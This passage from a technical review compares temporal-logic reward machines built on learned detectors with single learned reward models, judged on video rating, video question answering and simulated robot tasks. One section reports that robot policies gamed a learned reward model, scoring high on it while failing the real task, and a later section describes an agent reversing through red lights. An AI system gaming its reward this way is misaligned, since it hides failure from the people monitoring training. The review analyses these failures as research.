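Both approaches did reasonably well on single events, but the logic method did better on combinations of two or three. It also handled longer videos better. When event A ran from the start of a video until event B at the end, two GPT-3.5 models deteriorated within 500 seconds of video and GPT-4 dropped sharply from about 1,000 seconds, while the logic method held steady up to 2,400. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its drop is weak evidence about how a current language model would handle the same input.

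The test also favoured the rule because Choi and colleagues derived the correct answers by applying temporal formulas to the datasets' own object labels. This rules out a specification gap. Given perfect detections, a short program would make few errors, while GPT-4 had to imitate that program from a description. The result supports the defenders' point that the order of events needn't be learned when someone can write it down. It is weaker evidence about a single model that learns to judge whole videos. Choi and colleagues did find that two such models, Video-LLaMA and ViCLIP, lost accuracy as videos got longer or queries more complex, but those models also had different vision components.

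Changing the detector made a much larger difference than changing the reasoning. On "A until B" in the Waymo videos, F1 was 0.20 with the smallest detector and 0.83 with the best. On the three-object events in NuScenes, F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.52. These numbers fit well with the critic's claim that the difficulty lies in the detectors. Choi and colleagues concede that detectors working on one frame at a time can recognise a man on a horse but struggle with a man falling off one. The *dropped* detector would have the same problem.

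### Rating generated videos

Sharan and colleagues compared NeuS-V's scores with ratings from twenty people, who judged how well 640 videos, made by four generators from 160 prompts, matched their text. The correlation was between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the generator, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They report that this is more than five times the correlation of existing metrics. However, VBench, the main metric they compared it with, concentrates on visual quality, so it was not a strong baseline for measuring how well videos match their text.

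NeuS-V's correlation fell for all four generators between prompts with one temporal operator and prompts with two, from an average of 0.63 to 0.34. If explicit logic helps most with complicated prompts, the correlation should not have fallen. With three operators, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.78 across the generators, but only 20 prompts were that complex. A correlation of −0.01 from 20 videos is compatible with a true value between about −0.45 and 0.43.

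Sharan and colleagues also removed the logic and had vision-language models answer a list of questions about each video. The resulting scores agreed less with people's judgments, which they took as evidence that the same models do better with formal verification. But the versions without logic used LLaMa-3.2 and LLaVA-Video, while the main NeuS-V results came from InternVL2-8B. When they used LLaMa-3.2 in NeuS-V on single frames, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.16, against 0.29 to 0.51 for InternVL2-8B under the same conditions. They attribute LLaMa-3.2's poor result to overconfidence that calibration didn't fix. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the logic and how much from the vision model.

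A later test by other researchers was less favorable to NeuS-V. In *FVScore*, Do, Le and colleagues (2026) compared it with a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which pools several of its answers, and with FVScore, their own combination of detectors and temporal operators. Three of the four test sets consist of single-event prompts. The fourth, FVBench, which Do and colleagues built, has 200 prompts with several events, deadlines and exceptions. The table gives correlations with human ratings of how well video and text match.

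| Scorer | EvalCrafter | VideoFeedback | VideoFeedback2 | FVBench (multi-event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-V | 0.217 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.263 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as single judge | 0.691 | 0.428 | 0.615 | 0.360 |
| FVScore before adjustment to human ratings | 0.693 | 0.558 | 0.697 | 0.550 |
| FVScore | 0.734 | 0.564 | 0.705 | 0.579 |

The single judge beat NeuS-V on every set. FVScore beat the judge, and before the adjustment its lead was 0.002 on EvalCrafter and 0.19 on FVBench. That pattern favours the defenders, but Do and colleagues designed FVBench around the kinds of constraint that temporal operators express. FVScore also uses specialised tools for objects, depth and sound that the single judge lacks. Without its symbolic queries over a scene graph, FVScore's correlation on FVBench fell from 0.550 to 0.441.

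Do and colleagues attribute NeuS-V's poor performance to its use of multiplication, which means one misread frame can collapse the score for an "always" clause. Doubling the number of frames cut NeuS-V's correlation to about 0.1 on both FVBench and EvalCrafter. FVScore uses softer operators, scoring "always" as the average confidence over the frames and "eventually" as the maximum. Replacing these with strict temporal logic, while leaving the rest of FVScore unchanged, reduced the FVBench correlation from 0.550 to 0.091. Averaging every proposition over time, with no other temporal operator, gave 0.183. On the simpler VideoFeedback prompts, plain averaging did almost as well as the full set of soft operators (0.535 against 0.558).

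The soft operators give up much of the strictness that made the rule attractive. Suppose a robot drops a box in one frame out of 200 and the detector is certain about every frame. The strict clause □¬*dropped* scores 0, while the soft one scores 199/200, or 0.995. Averaging suits the rating of generated video, where a viewer may forgive a one-frame glitch, but as a reward it would barely penalise the drop. Taking the maximum for "eventually" also does not fix the false-credit problem.

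### Questions about long videos

*NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to answer questions about video. It translates a question into a formula, uses InternVL2-8B to detect the formula's propositions, and passes the part of the video that satisfies the formula to an answering model. On multiple-choice questions about the order of events in LongVideoBench, whose videos last up to an hour, this raised accuracy from 50.44% to 60.09% when Qwen2.5-VL answered the questions and from 49.56% to 58.33% when GPT-4o did. On film scenes from CinePile, Qwen2.5-VL improved less, from 50.73% to 53.66%.

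The LongVideoBench percentages are consistent with a set of 228 questions. On that set, using the selected stretch of video corrected 42 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and made 22 correct answers wrong. Shah and colleagues explain that one missed detection can make the whole formula fail, so the answering model never receives the right passage. With Qwen2.5-VL as the detector, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 52.63%, eliminating about two thirds of the gain.

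The two setups used the same answering model but examined different amounts of video, since the model alone received 32 frames and the full pipeline also ran a detector over the video. Shah and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the logic by prompting a vision-language model to pick relevant segments directly. Accuracy was 40.09%, far below the 58.33% with logic. The gap was 18.7 percentage points for videos of up to ten minutes and 18.0 for longer ones, so it didn't grow with length in this test. But the prompted selector is a weak baseline, because its accuracy was also below what GPT-4o achieved with 32 evenly spaced frames and no selection.

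The gap is smaller with newer models. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LongVideoBench comparison with four answering models and added a faster version of the method.

| Answering model | Alone (%) | With NeuS-QA (%) | With RT-NeuS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 59.61 | 61.89 | 67.10 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 57.98 | 61.89 | 66.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.70 | 61.56 | 63.84 |
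| LLaVA-Video-7B | 49.84 | 54.07 | 54.40 |

InternVL2.5-8B, the strongest model on its own, gained only 2.3 points from NeuS-QA but 7.5 points from RT-NeuS. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to a single change. After the model checker finds a stretch of video that satisfies the formula, RT-NeuS keeps only the parts in which a detector found one of the propositions. This change raised accuracy from 60.18%, slightly below NeuS-QA's 61.89%, to 67.10%. The extra gain therefore comes more from discarding filler than from better reasoning about order.

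The formula itself can also be wrong. In Liang and colleagues' running example, a man finds tree branches, strips off the bark and then uses them. They write this as (◇*finds* ∧ ◇*debarks*) U *uses*, where U means "until". Under the usual definition, the part before U must hold at every step until *uses* becomes true. If the man finds the branches in minute 5 and first uses them in minute 50, ◇*finds* is false in minute 49 and the formula rejects the video. A video that opens with the man using the branches satisfies the formula whatever happens later. The formula ◇(*finds* ∧ ◇(*debarks* ∧ ◇*uses*)) would express the intended order. This example shows that specification errors can occur in work on formal verification and that a reader who knows the operators can find them without running anything, but it doesn't establish how often automatic translation makes them.

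Speed is another obstacle to using these scorers as rewards. On one high-end graphics processor, NeuS-QA averaged 14.4 seconds for a 15-second clip and 936 seconds for an hour of video, and RT-NeuS reduced these to 8.1 and 64 seconds. At 8.1 seconds each, scoring 100,000 short robot episodes would take more than nine days, although a scorer used as a reward could skip some steps, such as translating the same instruction again.

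Goel, Sharan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering*, state that all earlier neuro-symbolic video methods applied temporal logic after the fact and never as a training signal. Their own system trains on detected propositions, rewarding a model for the share of required objects and events that appear in the clips it retrieves. The reward does not depend on the order in which the model finds them, because a search may reasonably find a later event first.

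## Training agents in simulators with each kind of reward

Two papers train agents in simulators on each kind of reward, rather than only scoring recordings. Li and colleagues build both rewards from the same labelled traces, and Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use the same vision-language model for both. In both papers, agents trained with detectors under a reward machine did better on every task than agents trained with a single learned reward model, usually by a wide margin. However, the temporal rule can't explain the advantage on some of those tasks.

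### From labelled traces to a policy

Once Li and colleagues have trained the labelling function L̂ on their labelled traces, someone writes a reward machine over its propositions, and the agent trains on it in a loop:

1. The policy π(a | s, u) picks an action from the environment state s and the machine state u, and the environment moves to s′.
2. The detectors produce the label L̂(s′).
3. The machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L̂(s′)) and pays r = δᵣ(u, L̂(s′)).
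4. The learning algorithm updates the policy, and the loop repeats until the machine reaches a terminal state.

During this loop the agent has no access to true labels or true rewards, which the experimenters keep for evaluation.

The experimenters tested the method in two simulators. GeoGrid is an 8 × 8 grid with a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. Its five propositions give the colour and shape of the object under the agent. The training data was 5,000 traces of 100 random moves each. DrawerWorld has a robot gripper, two drawers and three boxes. Its eleven propositions cover which drawers are open, which boxes are in the air and which box is in which drawer. For its training data, the experimenters steered the robot manually through 350 traces, in each of which it handled at most one box. The DrawerWorld detectors read object positions as numbers, so they avoid the difficulties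 of working from camera images.

### Measuring progress with minimum and maximum

A robot that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so Li and colleagues add the progress signal mentioned earlier. It combines value estimates by taking their maximum for "or" and their minimum for "and". The estimates come from primitive value functions, 10 in GeoGrid and 22 in DrawerWorld. Each function V_x(s) estimates the discounted value, from state s, of a reward of 1 for making x true. This value is γ^k if the agent is certain to make x true in k steps.

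The maximum can only err on the low side, and the minimum only on the high side. The maximum can be too low because the agent may satisfy "x or y" sooner than it could satisfy either one chosen in advance. For instance, "red or not red" is true immediately, even if each half is slow to reach from some states.

The value of a machine state follows from the conditions on its outgoing transitions. For a transition with condition φ, reward r and next state u′, the estimate is

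V(s, u) ≈ max over transitions of V_φ(s) × (r + γ v(u′)),

where v(u′) is a rough value computed from the machine alone. In GeoGrid, γ is 0.97 and the calculation of v discounts each transition as though it took ten steps. The Sequence task asks the agent to visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one. Its three working states get v = 0.401, 0.544 and 0.737. Suppose the agent has visited the red triangle and is four steps from the green one. If the progress estimates are accurate, its value is 0.97⁴ × 0.97 × 0.737, or about 0.63, and one step closer raises it to 0.65. The agent gets a small reward for that step.

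In its standard form, the extra reward is γV(s′, u′) − V(s, u). Over a whole episode these terms cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so a bad progress estimate can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Detector errors can, because they change the reward that the machine gives. Li and colleagues left out the γ because training then worked much better, but this gave up part of the protection against bad progress estimates. The agent then gets a small reward for staying where the estimated value is high, about 3% of the estimate per step in GeoGrid.

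### A single model that knew the tests in advance

Li and colleagues call the single reward model in this comparison "bespoke" because they trained it for the test tasks themselves, an advantage that a developer would rarely have. It is a recurrent network that reads the history and predicts the reward, the value and the end of the episode for every test task. They obtained its training targets by running each test machine over the true labels of the same traces. They trained the detectors without reference to any task.

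Policies for both designs were then trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. The table gives the average return over five runs, measured with true labels. The column without a progress signal shows results for the same detectors and machine when the policy was trained on only the machine's own reward.

| Task | Mean in training traces | Single reward model | Machine, no progress signal | Machine, with progress signal |
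|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.04 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Loop (Sequence, repeated) | 0.04 | 0 | 4.68 | 5.36 |
| Logic (six objects, ordered by colour) | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Safety (three colours in order, no triangles) | −0.84 | −0.14 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Lift-Red-Box | 41.7 | 0 | 0 | 1538 |
| Pickup-Each-Box (in order) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Show-Green-Box (open its drawer if closed, then lift) | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 |

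In GeoGrid, the single model predicted almost no reward except on the Safety task, so policies trained on the other tasks had almost nothing to learn from. In DrawerWorld, it predicted large rewards for the wrong behaviour. The robot policies earned high returns under their own reward model and close to zero under the true labels, which Li and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The true return started near zero, because an untrained robot rarely lifts anything, so it could hardly fall. But a developer watching only the learned reward would have thought training was going well.

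The detectors' reward was nearly perfect in GeoGrid, and on every task in both simulators the true return rose as the policy raised the learned return. Training ran for 2.5 to 20 million steps, depending on the task. This is the better of the two papers' tests of whether a reward stays accurate when a policy optimises it, because the policies were free to find states where the detectors were wrong. The test is mild, though, because it isn't hard to tell from coordinates whether a box is in the air.

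### How far scarce successes explain the result

Success was rare in the data, which probably explains much of the GeoGrid result. A mean return of 0.04 on Sequence implies about 200 completed runs, so the single model had roughly 200 rewarded steps among 500,000. By comparison, *red* was true on about 15,600 of those steps if the random agent spread its time evenly over the grid. The Safety task fits this explanation, since at least 84% of its traces ended in the −1 penalty and it was the only GeoGrid task on which the single model predicted something other than zero. The policy trained on that model averaged −0.14, which suggests that it learned to stay off the triangles most of the time but did not learn to finish.

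A scarcity of successful traces explains the robot results less well. The mean return on Show-Green-Box was 0.22, so about 77 of the 350 traces succeeded, but the policy trained on the single model's reward never did.

The result on Lift-Red-Box is even stranger, because the task has no order for a temporal rule to track. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the red box is in the air, so the reward is just the truth value of one proposition. The training traces contain about 14,600 such steps, and the single model had the same positive examples as the detector. Even so, the machine with learned detectors scored 1538 and the single model scored 0, the largest numerical gap in the paper.

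One plausible reason is that the detector uses only the current moment, whereas the single model uses the whole history, and a policy in training soon produces histories unlike any of the 350 the single model was trained on. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, the detector helped by ignoring the past, and a designer can make a single model do that too. The progress signal also mattered, because the machine and detectors scored 0 on all three robot tasks without it.

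### One vision-language model used in two ways

Parac and Ardon use Gemma-4-31B, an open vision-language model, instead of human annotators to label their propositions. They ask it about one proposition at a time, such as whether the drawer is open. They then train a small network to reproduce its answers. Running this network takes less compute than querying the large model at every step.

Two baselines use the same model to judge the whole task. The success judge receives the full instruction and the frames in order, and identifies the first frame in which the task is complete. Generative Value Learning (GVL) gives the model the frames in random order and has it estimate a completion percentage for each. A third baseline imitates the behaviour in the dataset and uses no reward.

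The experiments use three simulators. The first is a version of GeoGrid with ten fixed layouts. OGBench-Scene has a robot arm, a drawer, a window, a cube and two locks, and MiniWorld-Pickup has three boxes and three balls in a room that the agent sees in first person. In the main experiments, the policies learn offline from a fixed set of traces. The table shows average success over five runs, except for Loop, where it shows completed cycles relative to training with true labels.

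| Task | Imitation | GVL | Success judge | Machine with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| GeoGrid: Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| OGBench: Open drawer and window | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| OGBench: Close both, then lock both | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
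| OGBench: Cube in drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| OGBench: Cube in drawer, window open | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| MiniWorld: Three boxes in order | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: Six objects, ordered by colour | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld: Three balls in order, never a box | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| MiniWorld: Ball, box, ball | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

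The reward machine with detectors averages 0.83 across the twelve tasks, while imitation, GVL and the success judge all average between 0.19 and 0.20. On average, then, policies trained with the whole-task rewards did about as well as policies that copied the data. This shows how badly a general-purpose model can judge a whole task, but it also means that the reward machine was compared with weak baselines.

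These results are weaker evidence than Li and colleagues' of what happens under hard optimisation, because an offline policy can't explore to find new states that fool the detectors. For every method, Parac and Ardon also picked the checkpoint that performed best in evaluations during training and reported its success on fresh episodes. This would hide the pattern that Karwowski and colleagues describe, in which the true reward first rises and then falls.

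### Smaller questions or better memory

The reward machine splits a task into smaller questions and keeps track of which steps are complete. To find out why it helps, Parac and Ardon tested these two functions separately on 200 optimal GeoGrid runs, in which progress scores should rise steadily over time. They measured the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the steps, which is 1 when the scores always rise.

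| Task | How the model scored progress | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Red object or triangle | One question about both | 0.931 |
| Red object or triangle | Separate questions, then the maximum | 0.944 |
| Triangle, then circle | One question about the whole task | 0.541 |
| Triangle, then circle | The same, with visited objects redrawn in yellow | 0.878 |
| Triangle, then circle | Separate scoring before and after the triangle | 0.986 |

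Splitting the "or" question made a difference of 0.013, which could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.010. Keeping track of the completed step made a large difference, and so did simply making completed steps visible in the picture. This directly supports the defenders' claim that a machine is useful for remembering order.

However, a scorer can do well on this measure just by telling the first half from the second. If the halves are equally long, that alone gives a correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87. GVL also has unusually little information about the order of events, because it deliberately shuffles the frames to keep the model from scoring later frames higher merely for being later. The success judge received its frames in order and still produced a policy with a success rate of 0.14 on Sequence, so ordered frames alone weren't enough.

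The experiment measures how well the scores are ordered, which may not match how often the policy succeeds. Adding GVL's progress estimates for each proposition to the machine's reward hardly changed final success on the twelve tasks. On GeoGrid's Sequence task, it sped up early learning but could hurt the final result. It didn't speed up early learning on Logic and Safety, and Parac and Ardon attribute this to the minimum overestimating progress on "and" conditions.

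Memory doesn't explain the gap on the cube task, either. The instruction is to place the cube into the drawer, and Gemma correctly classified whether the cube was in the drawer on 99.3% of frames. The success judge was given nearly the same question, but the policy trained on its reward succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 87% for the policy trained on the machine's reward. A simpler machine, without extra states for steps such as unlocking, reached 84% while treating every label as correct.

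The difference in how the models were prompted is the more likely cause. Each detector prompt included one example frame where the proposition was true and one where it was false, while the success judge had no examples. The judge also named at most one moment of success per trace, while the detectors labelled the whole trace, which averaged 1,000 steps. A single judge that was given example frames and asked about each frame would have been a closer comparison.

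### What wrong labels cost

Gemma's labels were 99.6% accurate in GeoGrid but only 85.7% accurate in OGBench-Scene. Its worst detector there, for whether the window was fully open, was right on 59.0% of frames, compared with 63.9% for always answering "no". Even so, the policy for opening the drawer and the window succeeded 98% of the time.

Parac and Ardon achieved this by tracking the probability of each machine state, using each detector's measured error rates and rules such as "the window must be unlocked before it can open". When the machine treated the same labels as correct, success fell to 0.59, below the success judge's 0.73. On the other eleven tasks, this version also beat both whole-task rewards, though the margin was small on the task of closing and locking (0.16 to 0.10).

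That closing-and-locking task, Close+Lock, shows the largest remaining loss. Success was 0.53 with Gemma's labels and 0.97 with true ones, which Parac and Ardon attribute to the detectors' trouble recognising a closed drawer and window. But a different offline algorithm, Flow Q-Learning, reached 0.92 with a reward built from the same Gemma labels. It did worse on the two cube tasks, with 0.61 and 0.47 against 0.87 and 0.73. How much detector errors reduce success thus also depends on the learning algorithm, which makes it hard to set a minimum accuracy for detectors.

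In a second experiment, Parac and Ardon controlled the errors directly. They flipped each true label in GeoGrid at random with a fixed probability, both in the training data and when they ran the finished policy.

| Task and flip rate | Episodes in which flips corrupt the machine state | Success, labels at face value | Success, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
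| Logic, 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Logic, 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Safety, 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Safety, 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Safety, 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.79 |

The second column applies to a machine that treats every label as correct. At a 2% flip rate on Logic, 54% of episodes kept the right machine state and 55% succeeded. The two percentages match less closely in the other rows but follow the same pattern. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic for independent errors, which are the easy case.

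### Reusing one set of detectors

Both papers reuse one set of detectors across several tasks, which a defender of the design would expect to save the most work. Li and colleagues used five detectors for four GeoGrid tasks and eleven for three robot tasks. Their strongest evidence is Pickup-Each-Box, where the policy succeeded every time although the agent never handles a second box in the training traces. The detectors therefore kept working in situations outside their training data. This is easier with coordinates than with images, since moving one box can't hide another from the detector. The result for Show-Green-Box was weaker, at 0.61.

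Temporal rules over learned detectors save labelling and detector training. Li and colleagues still had to train a policy from scratch for each new task, with millions of steps in the simulator. Parac and Ardon also trained a new policy for each task, but from the same fixed traces. They labelled the propositions once for all four tasks in each simulator, which took about 30 GPU-hours in GeoGrid, 70 in OGBench-Scene and 125 in MiniWorld-Pickup. A fifth task using the same propositions would need no more labelling, whereas a whole-task judge would have to process all the traces again with the new instruction.

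The experiment is a weaker test of reuse on unforeseen tasks because nobody added a task after the labelling was complete. The method also derives its propositions from the descriptions of all the test tasks together. In GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup, even the traces came from a program that followed the test machines, taking a useful step 70% or 90% of the time and acting randomly otherwise.

Other research on temporal logic reports a stronger kind of reuse, in which the agent carries out new instructions without further training. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate (2025), is one such method, but Parac and Ardon point out that it and similar methods assume a perfect labelling function. Skill machines, by Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2024), combine existing skills for new reward machines. Li and colleagues note that this approach needs a finite set of goal states fixed in advance, and they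 don't list it among the few methods that avoid relying on outside labels. These results support the claim that explicit rules make policies reusable, but they can't show whether policies stay reusable when the detectors make errors. Parac and Ardon mention a concurrent method by Pannacci and colleagues (2026) that learns its own symbols and handles new formulas without retraining, but only in simple two-dimensional environments.

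To test whether detectors need true labels, Parac and Ardon trained policies online in GeoGrid using detectors that had learned from the answers of Gemma, a vision-language model, and compared them with policies whose detectors had learned from true labels. The detectors trained on Gemma's answers were right on almost every frame, and the two sets of policies had the same final success on every task. This suggests that a vision-language model can replace hand-written labelling code when the propositions are as simple as coloured shapes on a grid.

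### How fair the comparisons are

Both papers define the true outcome as the reward from the expert's reward machine when it is given true labels. No person judged whether the robots had done what the instruction meant. By this measure the expert's rule can't be misspecified, so a single learned reward model can at best tie with it. In Pickup-Each-Box, a policy that lifted the boxes in the right order but threw each one would still get a perfect score of 1.00, because the rule doesn't prohibit dropping them.

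The tasks also suit the design. Most of the fifteen distinct tasks across the two papers combine several subgoals, often in a fixed order. Their propositions concern colours, shapes, locks and lifted boxes. None resembles "harmed", or even the difference between dropping a box and putting it down, so the experiments do not test the relocation objection's strongest cases. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the detector runs only on frames in which the agent performs its pick-up action, which removes most chances for a false alarm.

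Li and colleagues' comparison is partly fair because their single model trained on the same traces, with targets computed from the same labels, and had information about the test tasks. But the data contained few successes for most GeoGrid tasks, and a developer who meant to use a single model would collect more. Fresh human judgements during training, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, might also have revealed the robot's high-scoring failures early. Finding out how many successful traces the single model would need to catch up would require an experiment that varies their number.

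The reward machine also receives other help that Parac and Ardon's baselines lack. Experts wrote the propositions, the machines and the prior probabilities used in training. Each detector's error rates came from comparing its output with true labels on a sample of traces. These rates needn't be exact at a 2% flip rate on GeoGrid's Logic task, where assuming half or twice the true rate lowered success by at most 0.02. At a 5% flip rate, however, assuming twice the true rate reduced success to 0.

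Parac and Ardon also tested whether the experts were necessary, without training any policies. They had Gemma write a machine for each of the twelve tasks ten times and compared each machine with the expert's. They counted two machines as equivalent if the same shortest sequences of labels, up to length 15, completed the task in both. When Gemma also had to invent the propositions, 114 of 120 machines were equivalent to the expert's. The other six were malformed, for instance because they had two contradictory transitions for the same label, and a program can detect such mistakes.

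With the experts' propositions, all 120 runs passed when Gemma wrote a small machine for each independent subgoal and a program combined them. When Gemma wrote the whole machine at once, only 87 of 120 runs passed, and none passed on three of the four OGBench tasks, where the subgoals can happen in more than one order. The prompts also contained hand-written facts about each simulator, such as that the cube can enter the drawer only while the drawer is open.

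A well-formed machine can still be wrong, and that is harder to notice. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write the machine for GeoGrid's Logic task. Their own version has ten states and eighteen transitions. Each of GPT-4o's five attempts had one incorrect transition that changed the reward, while OpenAI's o3 model got every attempt right. Li and colleagues also give two conflicting descriptions of the Safety task, one with blue before green and the other with green before blue, so a machine can't be correct for both.

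There are stronger single models than the ones in these two papers. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a reward model on ratings from a vision-language model. This method beat the others on six of seven tests of robot manipulation and household navigation. Its policies did better at picking up and putting down an object than policies trained on a sparse reward for completing the task. These tasks are short and require little memory of the order of steps. *Large Reward Models* (2026) fine-tunes vision-language models to compare robot states, estimate progress and recognise completion. Neither direct comparison includes a model fine-tuned this way.

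*Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (Roy, Barbeau and colleagues, 2025) retrained several recent reward models with the same underlying network, fine-tuning data and test environments. A simple training objective did better than the more elaborate published ones, which suggests that much of the reported progress came from data and architecture. A future test of reward machines against fine-tuned reward models would also have to hold data and architecture fixed, and give both sides the same example frames.

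## What happens when the detectors are wrong

Detector errors change both the reward a reward machine gives and the machine state, which the policy uses as its memory of the task. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect on memory. Its agents received the true reward during training, computed from true labels, but never saw those labels. They had to estimate the machine state from unreliable detectors, both during training and afterwards. So when one of these agents goes wrong, the cause is its estimate of what it has done so far, not the reward.

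Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the choice of detectors doesn't change the best achievable behaviour in this setting, because the policy also sees the full history and could work out everything it needs from that. In practice, agents with a memory but no machine made little progress on any of the test tasks. A policy that relies on an estimated machine state learns much faster, but a bad estimate can mislead it.

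### Three ways to estimate the machine state

Let hₜ be the history of observations and actions up to step t, and let M be a learned model that reads it. The Naive method treats the detectors' verdicts as true. M outputs one label at each step, and the machine moves accordingly:

ûₜ = δᵤ(ûₜ₋₁, M(hₜ)).

Because each estimate builds on the last, one wrong label can corrupt all the later ones.

Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability bₜ(u) for each machine state u. Here M gives a probability to every possible label σ, and the update adds up all the ways of arriving in u:

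bₜ(u) = Σ 1[δᵤ(u′, σ) = u] × bₜ₋₁(u′) × M(hₜ)(σ).

The sum runs over all previous machine states u′ and all labels σ. The term in square brackets is 1 if σ moves the machine from u′ to u, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the probabilities treats the label at each step as independent of the labels before it.

Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) has no step-by-step update. M, typically a recurrent network, reads the whole history and directly outputs the probability of each machine state:

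bₜ = M(hₜ).

Li, Chen and colleagues call a method consistent if, for some ideal M, its estimate equals the true probability of each machine state given the history. The definition covers only whether the method could work with the best possible detectors, regardless of how well anyone can train M.

| Method | What M predicts | Consistent if the agent observes the full state | Consistent if it observes only part of it |
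|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One label per step | Yes | No |
| IBU | A probability for each label | Yes | No |
| TDM | A probability for each machine state | Yes | Yes |

Naive fails under partial observability because it can't represent uncertainty. If a box has fallen with probability 0.5, Naive has to choose between "failed" and "not failed". IBU can represent the 0.5 but can't lower it later. Suppose the robot's arm hides the red box at the moment of release, and a fall and a gentle placement are equally likely. IBU moves half of its probability to "failed". The next frame shows the box upright and undamaged, which rules out a fall. The probability of "failed" should now be 0, but no transition leads out of that state, so IBU keeps it at 0.5 or higher whatever M outputs. TDM can correct the estimate because it rereads the whole history at every step.

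### Digging in the same place twice

The assumption of independence causes a different error. Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate it with the earlier example of a mining robot that has to bring gold to a depot. Four cells of its grid contain gold and two contain iron pyrite. For each cell, the robot has only a probability that it contains gold.

Suppose the robot digs at a cell with a probability of 0.3. IBU then gives a probability of 0.3 to the machine state "has gold". If the robot digs there again, the figure rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After k digs it is

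1 − 0.7ᵏ,

or 0.83 after five digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability is still 0.3, because either every dig at that cell produces gold or none does. The formula has the same form as the earlier calculation of false reports over an episode, and it likewise holds only for independent readings. If the robot instead dug once in each of two such cells, and their contents were independent, 0.51 would be correct.

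For this small grid, TDM is IBU with an extra rule that only the first dig in each cell counts. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so its designers can't easily write a rule to identify readings that repeat an earlier one. TDM therefore uses a trained network in the larger tasks.

The trained policies reflected their estimates. The IBU robot dug repeatedly in the same places before it went to the depot. The Naive robot dug at a nearby pyrite cell with an estimated 0.6 probability of gold, treated the gold as certain and left at once. The TDM robot dug in several different cells. All three policies received a record of which of the six cells they had already dug, so each had the information it needed for the better strategy.

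### Running a red light and avoiding the kitchen

Two larger tasks use image observations and hide part of the environment. In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to collect a package and then returns home. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each stage. It also penalizes running a red light, but applies the penalty only when the agent gets home. The agent's camera faces forward, so the agent can't see the light if it reverses through the junction.

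The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label for a reverse crossing is "no violation". Naive records that label as fact, and its agent learned to reverse through the junction whatever the color of the light. The true reward included the penalty, but the penalty came much later, and the machine state at the time of crossing did not show that a violation might have occurred. IBU did record that possibility, and its agent, like the TDM agent, faced the junction and waited for green.

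In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen. While the robot is outside, the best possible detector gives each chore a 1/3 probability of being done at every step. IBU treats these as independent chances, so after t steps its probability that a given chore was done at some point is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 0.98 for each chore and 0.95 for all three, while the true probability that all three are done is 1/27, or about 0.04. The IBU agent wandered around outside the kitchen and never cleaned it. Opening the kitchen door and doing each chore carried a small penalty of 0.05, which gave the agent a reason to avoid both if it believed the work was already done.

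The Naive agent did well in Kitchen because its records, though often wrong, led it to go into the kitchen and look. It recorded every chore as not done, since 1/3 is below one half.

| Method | Gold mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Reverses through, even on red | Enters and cleans |
| IBU | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Waits for green | Stays outside |
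| TDM | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Enters and cleans |

More training data for the detectors wouldn't have prevented these failures. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li, Chen and colleagues kept training the detectors on data from the current policy, so the data was practically unlimited and matched the agent's own behaviour. The errors remained because the relevant facts couldn't be observed. The fault lay in how the method combined the detectors' outputs over time, whereas the relocation objection places the difficulty in the detectors themselves.

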